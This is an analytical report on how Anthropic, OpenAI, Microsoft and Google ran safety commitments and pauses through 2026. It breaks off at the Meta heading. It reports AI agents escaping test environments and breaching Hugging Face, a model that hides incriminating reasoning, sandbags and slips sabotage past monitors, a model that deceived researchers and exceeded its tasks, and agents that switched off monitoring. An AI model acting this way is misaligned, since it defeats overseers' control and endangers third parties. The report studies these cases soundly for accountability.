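The main replacement is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers every publicly available model and any internal model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must describe each danger, the evidence about it and the safeguards against it, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic makes a significantly riskier model available internally between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

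The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the report is good enough and what happens next. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the directors, normally hear about the decision afterward. They must approve the report in advance only if a major reason for going ahead is that rivals' models make the world dangerous anyway, a justification that previously required fewer approvals. In that case, Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors and what it has done to persuade governments to act.

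About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. In a fuller external review, experts read a nearly complete report and publish their opinion. Anthropic must get this review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's leaders decide whether a model is highly capable. Since version 3.2, the trust can order a review in other cases. It must also approve the reviewers.

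The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety projects with deadlines. Anthropic describes them as public goals, "not hard commitments", and promises to grade its progress openly. It also says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them.

The board can change any of this after consulting the trust, and Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

### The case for withdrawing the pledge

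Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of version 3, defended the change by arguing that a pause by one company helps nobody. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it was withdrawing the pledge in advance.

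The race models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh support only a weaker version of this. In Gan's model, one firm's restraint still helps somewhat, and in Fudenberg and Koh's it is worthwhile when risk is high. A pause by one company can therefore do some good, mostly when the danger is greatest.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar point about setting an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes a "Race to the Top". Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and once a few of them had told the companies they turned down why, those companies became much more interested in it. He thinks people underestimate this effect. If he is right, a pledge to pause might also have spread, or at least made it embarrassing for rivals to have nothing like it. He could answer that a testing method is much easier to copy than a pause,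 and that after more than two years the pledge had not led to a common rule.

Anthropic's second argument is that the higher levels of safeguards may not be feasible. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had managed the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but that higher levels might be impossible without help. It cited a report on the security of model weights by RAND, a research organization. RAND considers its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but said it preferred to admit the problem. Feasibility is the strongest part of its case, because a pledge to pause until safeguards are in place becomes a pledge to stop indefinitely if nobody can build them. But this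 was foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic says it had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it reached those levels.

Karnofsky also argued that the old thresholds discouraged honest findings. If a company has to stop when it finds that a model is dangerous, everyone whose work would stop has a reason to find that it isn't. This incentive matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was by 2026. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but such trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended.

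The same difficulty arose with automated research. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. It conceded that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it would have liked. The nonprofit METR later reviewed the conclusion about automated research in that month's Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had outgrown most of its autonomy tests, and the conclusion rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

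The process was highly exposed to the pressure Karnofsky described, though there is no evidence that those 16 people slanted their answers. Anthropic could have addressed that pressure without adopting his remedy, by keeping its pledge to pause and letting outsiders decide when a model had reached the threshold. Instead, it reduced the consequences of admitting that a model had reached the threshold and left that judgment with its own leaders.

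### Whether the pledge was binding

Critics mainly complained that Anthropic's staff had for years presented the RSP as binding on the company. They had good grounds. At least one employee publicly welcomed the first version as a formal commitment, the company's documents also used the word "commitment", and GovAI describes the original pause as something Anthropic had committed to.

Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned in its text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had promised unconditionally to stop, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also took much of the responsibility for the change, which he had been urging for about a year.

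He is partly right about the text. Anyone who read the footnote in version 2.0 knew that a careless rival could release Anthropic from its safeguards. But that footnote dates from October 2024, and in the first year the exception was for rogue states and imminent catastrophes. Someone who joined the company in early 2024 because of the pledge could not have known how far the exception would stretch. According to Amodei, there were many such recruits. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. The promise attracted staff while it required little sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew it as the sacrifice it would require became clear.

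In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about decisions to release models, because it promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. That goes too far for the weapons safeguards, which Anthropic must maintain whatever its rivals do, but it is fair for more advanced AI. Outside the narrow situations in Appendix A, the company can follow every rule in version 3.4 and still release a model it considers very dangerous, provided it publishes its reasons and gets the required approvals.

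GovAI gave the new version a mixed review. It credits safety frameworks, the first of which was Anthropic's, with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has a separate document for complying with them. So disclosure is the part of the RSP that spread into law, and version 3 calls for more of it than version 2 did. The pledge to pause spread much less, and Anthropic has now withdrawn its own.

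### What the Roadmap has delivered

According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic has met most of the goals that have come due. It completed a study of how long it should keep customers' data, launched two experimental security projects and published a policy framework for governments.

Its clearest success was in red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses. The goal was to develop an internal method that could get past the weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward program combined. Anthropic tested an automated system on the eight questions it had given those outsiders, against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the humans had weeks or months. Anthropic finished in October 2026, almost three months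 early.

Anthropic also delayed or scaled back other goals. In May, ten days before the first phase of a project on extreme security was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to the end of September so that staff could work on more urgent security improvements. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, although it had given little attention to the physical security controls the goal included.

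Anthropic retired a goal on alignment in October, after the deadline passed. It had promised to check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave, and to test its alignment arguments thoroughly. It stopped running the data check routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It also admitted that it tested the arguments less extensively than intended.

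Anthropic set these goals and graded its own progress, so the successes it reports deserve some caution. But it also recorded the delay and the shortfalls, with dates and the original wording, so outsiders can see which promise changed.

### The Risk Reports and a moving threshold

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second in August, keeping to the promised interval. The August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably can't do much harm in secret and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than expected, and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

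The August report also disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors while its biological weapons filters were off, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had promised to maintain this safeguard regardless of what its rivals did, and Risk Reports are supposed to reveal failures of this kind.

Whether the reports can restrain Anthropic depends on the thresholds, and Anthropic changed two of them between February and August. The threshold for novel weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. Since version 3.3 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the danger it has in mind. In August the company said that its models might give such groups significant help, which was the old standard,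 but did not meet the new one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the threshold for automated AI research at twice the rate of progress that the company would expect without significant help from AI. If effective compute would otherwise grow 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' growth into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace of the past.

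Suppose progress used to be 9-fold a year, but other sources of progress have run out, so that it would fall to 3-fold without AI. If AI restores it to 9-fold, each year brings two years' worth of the progress expected without AI (3 × 3 = 9). That doubling would meet the speed test in version 3.1 of the policy. It would not meet the test in version 3.4, because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not runaway. But in this example its researchers would already depend heavily on AI, and the policy's outside review and promises to delay would still not take effect.

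Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and the August report covered models up to July 15. Anthropic concluded that the models did not meet the threshold but said "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. The trust had not requested an external review, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to request one next time.

METR reviewed the report's section on automated research anyway, with access to confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, and METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so. After reviewing the February report, METR expected changes to the public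 version, so outside reviewers seem to have some influence even when the policy doesn't require them.

Five days after METR published its second review, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) found the statement in a November 10 filing for the company's stock market listing. Anthropic based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold.

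Karnofsky could point to this as a success, since Anthropic admitted something that the old policy would have given it strong reasons to deny. The admission also required little of Anthropic. The rule on external review applies to models that have crossed the line, and Anthropic had not said that any existing model had. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no rival is near the same threshold, or strong evidence that every rival at or near it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. Two of the measures Anthropic had planned for this stage, central records of AI development and major security improvements, were not due until January and July 2027. Its Roadmap had put the arrival of automated research at early 2027 or later.

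Then, on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei called the company's new measures voluntary and unilateral. They weaken critics' prediction that Anthropic would never hold back without the pledge, as well as Anthropic's own argument that restraint by one company helps nobody. But Anthropic stopped only general releases, and Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. The 2023 pledge would have required Anthropic to stop training too, and not to resume until the safeguards were ready.

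## OpenAI's training pause of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest run for longer. In September it shelved a model it had planned to release. Anthropic, which in February had dropped its own pledge to pause, continued training.

### From test results to a decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose them because they could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

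Staff start with automated tests, each with a score, fixed in advance, that indicates a possible threshold crossing. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a skilled attacker could get out of it. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the plausible routes to severe harm, the safeguards against them and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, more evidence or stronger safeguards.

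The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. He or his designee also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without them. Outsiders test a model only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it. A board committee can review a decision and the board can reverse it, but until then everyone who advises or decides answers to the chief executive.

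The two capability thresholds carry different duties. For cybersecurity they are as follows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
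| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, and a halt until OpenAI has specified the standard they must meet |
| Before release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk |

In 2025 OpenAI had no standard for Critical safeguards. It promised to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had one, and said it expected to update its framework before a model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published that year, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it left open how much assurance the safeguards had to give. Under the framework's literal wording, OpenAI could end the halt just by writing the standard. It would still need sufficient safeguards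 to continue development, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

### What a careless rival would change

The competitor clause of April 2025 covers Critical systems as well as High ones. Before OpenAI lowers its requirements, it must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also limit the change to the ability in question and share information showing that it is still more careful than the rival.

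This is stricter than Anthropic's current policy because OpenAI's duty still applies when nobody can tell how careful a rival is, while Anthropic's promises to delay do not. But OpenAI can also take rivals into account without announcing any adjustment, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

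*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a press article published on the day of the change, linked the clause to growing pressure to deploy models quickly. It also mentioned earlier accusations that OpenAI had lowered its safety standards.

Some of those accusations concerned the time OpenAI allowed for testing. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week before launching the model that May. OpenAI denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting days to assess new models, down from months.

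In the framework it published that month, OpenAI argued for faster testing. The news site The Decoder reported that because OpenAI was releasing improved models more often, it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check those tests. Automated tests can cover known dangers in hours, but they are worse at finding behavior that nobody thought to test for, and a few days is too short for a laboratory trial.

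### The July incident

The danger in 2026 came from a test rather than a release. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered.

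Nobody was monitoring the model that reached Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest models, those that staff used in their work and those in its most advanced training runs. It later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. That may be true, but it also shows a gap in the framework, which could leave a model less protected during testing than after release. Most of the duties for a High model apply to release or large-scale internal use, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model above High.

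OpenAI first took an ordinary security measure. It stopped its frontier models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Much of the practice involves tools and code, so a badly secured training run poses the same danger as a badly secured test.

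### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the evening of August 6, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached Critical, the top threshold for cyber ability. It announced the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" that level of ability. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organizations test it. It had also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

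OpenAI disclosed the training pause only on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described the two-week pause as finished and said that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run "remains on hold". If the pause was over by then, it began by August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. A later statement also dates it to the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. The pause, the best-known part of the slowdown, therefore started before the Critical rule applied to anything.

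OpenAI set three conditions for the large run. It would use smaller training runs and tests to observe how the models behaved, confirm that its safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment. It gave no figures for any of these conditions.

The new safeguards required training and testing to take place in environments more strongly isolated from the internet and OpenAI's other systems. Automated monitors had to watch all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best released model at the time. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors spot something suspicious. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first,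 while a significant share of other work on Astra stayed on hold.

Whether the pause met the 2025 promise depends on how strictly one reads it. OpenAI kept training Astra where the new controls were in place, although it was still defining those controls and hadn't updated the framework as it had expected to. On a strict reading, it should have halted everything until the standard existed. In OpenAI's favor, it had determined only that Astra might be Critical, and acting on a suspicion is more careful than waiting for proof. But OpenAI, which was bound by the rule, interpreted "halt" to mean "halt whatever isn't ready".

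### Restart and release

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, ten days after announcing the hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. The same statement, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by human experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks.

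OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident, giving models very hard tasks and watching whether they attacked the systems around them instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

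OpenAI began the phased release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. It limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers that, according to Fortune (2026), included the US government. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards in the version for ordinary users sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

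When OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, it also reported that the model was harder to monitor, which made one of the main safeguards less reliable. OpenAI's monitors partly depend on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI pointed out that Astra was following instructions in most of these tests and that it broke fewer rules in ordinary ones.

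### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to follow with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (relayed in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but such faults do the most damage when a model works that way.

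In one respect, giving up the GPT-6.1 Astra launch showed more restraint than the August pause, because the launch was weeks away and OpenAI had no fresh break-in to respond to. The framework mattered less directly here, because its thresholds are based on what a model can do, and Astra's problem was how it behaved. Under the framework, good behavior is one possible safeguard, so evidence that a model with dangerous abilities is deceptive weakens the case for releasing it, even if its abilities haven't grown.

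The commercial loss was limited. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Had GPT-6.1 Astra come out in October as planned, customers would have had an upgrade 17 to 47 days sooner. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also came with stricter cyber safeguards that could hinder some security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

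### What the slowdown cost

Monitoring is the only expense for which OpenAI gave a figure. It adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) being monitored. If OpenAI monitored 40% of its inference, for example, its total inference compute would rise by 8%. Constantin reported that OpenAI said it would not charge customers for monitoring, so the company pays for it.

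The delays were probably more expensive, although OpenAI said only that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A spokesperson told Fortune that Astra was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because the company then spent extra time on safety. The large run was meant for later versions of Astra, so its delay could affect unannounced releases.

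OpenAI was under financial pressure to avoid delays when it paused training. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that OpenAI's revenue rose 18% between the first and second quarters, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. At the second-quarter rate, it was losing about $1.9 billion every two weeks, whether or not it was training. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed that it wasn't catching up.

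Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. On August 14, four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause for its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest Risk Report. OpenAI therefore reported a delay to investors just after its main competitor had told them not to expect one from Anthropic.

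OpenAI did not invoke the competitor clause in any of its statements on Astra, though the clause might have looked attractive at that point. It would have been hard to use because OpenAI would have had to confirm that a rival had a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, while Anthropic was publishing a long report to argue that its safeguards were good enough.

### Whether it was a safety pause at all

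Some commenters quoted by Liu suspected that "paused for safety" could become the standard explanation for a training run that was going badly. Others thought the pause was marketing, or asked what evidence users would see that OpenAI had finished securing its systems. These doubts were reasonable, because nobody outside the company can observe its training.

OpenAI was probably not using the pause to hide a technical failure in Astra itself. It released the model 16 days after describing the pause, and it had never announced a launch date, so it had no missed deadline to explain. A quiet delay would have attracted less attention from investors. Axios reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had given the same explanation earlier, at a security conference in the week of August 7, when he said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

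The suspicion that OpenAI's motive was marketing is harder to dismiss, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release freely is also advertising the model's capabilities. But OpenAI was also admitting that it had failed to contain its models. California's attorney general used that failure against the company in a lawsuit filed on November 16, accusing it of endangering the public and making deceptive promises about safety. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem and that it had responded openly, with technical reports and stronger safeguards.

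The large run was separate from the model that OpenAI released in September. No outsider has reported how the run was going before the hold, and OpenAI published no test that it had to pass before restarting. These facts would look the same if OpenAI had used those weeks to fix an ordinary training problem. It may well have done both safety work and ordinary repairs, since engineers who are rebuilding a training system for safety reasons can fix other problems at the same time.

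Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that ignores instructions and exceeds its assignment is dangerous, and also a bad product for companies that would pay to let it work unattended. OpenAI's decision may have protected both the public and the company's reputation with customers.

California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by publishing numerical conditions for a restart before it resumes training and letting outsiders check the results. The four organizations it invited in November to assess its models on its premises could do the checking.

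### Why OpenAI stopped

The break-in is the best explanation for the two-week training pause. It happened before the pause and exposed specific weaknesses, which OpenAI had a practical reason to fix before running more powerful models on the same systems. Many companies would have done something similar after a serious security failure, even without a published framework.

The framework mattered more for Astra. Without a Critical threshold, OpenAI would have had very good test results but no obligation to act on them. Because it had defined the threshold years earlier, staff could argue about whether the model met a written description, and once they couldn't rule it out, the company had to follow its rule or openly break it. Sam Altman presented the slowdown in these terms, writing that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outran safety. But the framework didn't specify which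 controls to install at the Critical level, and OpenAI had just learned much of that from the July incident.

Public attention probably contributed to OpenAI's pause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic was getting it too. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own in July, and in early August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by both companies' models. Anthropic still saw no need to pause. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's models had reached the internet after someone gave them access by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had escaped from a closed environment. OpenAI's rules also included a duty to halt, while Anthropic's no longer included a general duty to pause.

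OpenAI also had to think about its staff. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and several other safety leaders had recently left. Andrew Freedman, cofounder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. The departures gave the remaining safety staff some bargaining power when OpenAI most needed them.

The rule was easier to keep because keeping it took only weeks. According to Liu, Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI slowed down alone, improved its safeguards and had a model on sale within a month. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that restraint can benefit a single firm when risk is high, but not Anthropic's February argument that restraint by a single company is pointless.

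Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause, arguing that pacing should mean giving a lab enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. OpenAI chose the standard for Astra while under pressure to release the model, and is now rewriting the framework. It said in August that the new version would build on the old one and go further. Zhu found that companies' revisions have more often weakened their existing commitments, so the wording of the new Critical rule will matter more than that statement.

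The next hold may also last longer. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. OpenAI needed about four weeks to satisfy itself about Astra and has not said how long it would wait for a model it could not secure.

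## Release reviews at Microsoft, Google and Meta

OpenAI's August 2026 slowdown concerned one flagship model that the company's leaders were already watching. Microsoft, Google and Meta release far more products and updates than their reviewers can study closely, so someone must first decide which ones need close review. At all three companies, that decision has proved easier to influence than the review itself.

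### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into products such as the search engine Bing. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds for powerful models. A model that reaches one goes to a joint Deployment Safety Board for review before its first release or a later deployment. The review includes a search for previously unknown abilities. Microsoft said the process began in 2021, "well ahead of regulation", and that the companies had used it for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

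In 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft quietly started testing a new version of Bing on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, described the test in a New York Times article that June. Some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained GPT-4, and Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users. According to Kokotajlo, the board then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

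His account was secondhand, and Microsoft rejected it. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. In 2023, Semafor had carried a vaguer statement from Microsoft that the Indian tests involved earlier models.

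Microsoft later confirmed the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an Indian news report on an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow and Marantz, who drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

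Users in India complained about the chatbot during the test in November 2022, about three months before Microsoft launched the new Bing elsewhere (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI also warned Microsoft before the launch about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. After the launch, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had assessed the technology thoroughly before releasing it. Even if it had, it released the chatbot with a fault that early users had already run into.

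OpenAI's directors knew little about this because they relied on Sam Altman for information about the safety board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told them the board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors about the test in India.

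The safety board could refuse a release only if somebody submitted it. Microsoft already had access to the model, so it could start a test without asking anyone. OpenAI could have prevented this with a technical control, such as withholding the model until the board approved the release. This would have delayed every Microsoft release, including the harmless ones.

Microsoft also has its own reviews. In its voluntary commitments from July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised that experts independent of the product team would attack every high-risk system before deployment to find its weaknesses. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report to the OECD, staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of any "sensitive use", meaning one that could significantly affect people's life opportunities, safety or human rights. These projects then get extra checks. The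 notification rule has a similar weakness to the joint board with OpenAI, because reviewers depend on someone recognizing that a project is sensitive and telling them. It is unconfirmed whether the joint board still reviews releases as of the end of 2026.

### Google's late model card

Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the safety assessments of new models. Google publishes results in model cards, and it pledged to publish such reports at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

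On March 25, 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free and promoted it as its most capable model yet, but published no model card. Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on April 3 that the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google had still not published a card on April 9, when Fortune (2025) reported that the company appeared to have violated its pledges.

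The card that followed was six pages long. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed report would come with the final version of the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and said its lateness was worrying. A longer report appeared in late June, three months after the launch.

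In August, 60 UK legislators accused Google of failing to honor its international commitments. Their open letter asked the company to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly available (Fortune, 2025) and to set a timetable for future safety reports. Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated their commitments as optional. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. But the company gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to launch.

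Google can reasonably argue that a promise to publish a report isn't necessarily a promise to publish it on launch day. A late model card doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests. Much of the danger from a new model may also arise before launch, while only the company's own staff are using it.

The "experimental" label is harder to defend because Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to everyone, and users face the same risks whatever a company calls the release. The label would make sense for a trial with a few hundred people. OpenAI made a similar distinction that spring when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Both companies owed a report and excused themselves through their own choice of category. It is unconfirmed whether Google has since adopted the legislators' definition of deployment or a fixed deadline.

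### Slower review for research papers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research papers. The lab could delay generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing.

There are good safety reasons to vet papers. A paper that explains how to get past a model's filters also helps attackers, and a delay gives developers time to fix the weakness. But the staff who spoke to the newspaper mostly described a commercial purpose, keeping useful techniques from competitors. One of them said the company had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to Google DeepMind told the newspaper that the company routinely publishes such security research under a policy of responsible disclosure.

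An outsider who sees only that a paper is late can't tell whether the delay was meant to hinder attackers or rivals. Even the reviewers may find it hard to separate the two purposes, since the same paper can help both groups. The vetting shows that Google DeepMind can run a slow review in a fast-moving market. A six-month wait for a paper protects the company's lead, whereas waiting a few weeks for a model card would have postponed a launch. Competition therefore lengthened the review of papers at about the time it was putting pressure on model documentation.

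### Meta's instant decisions

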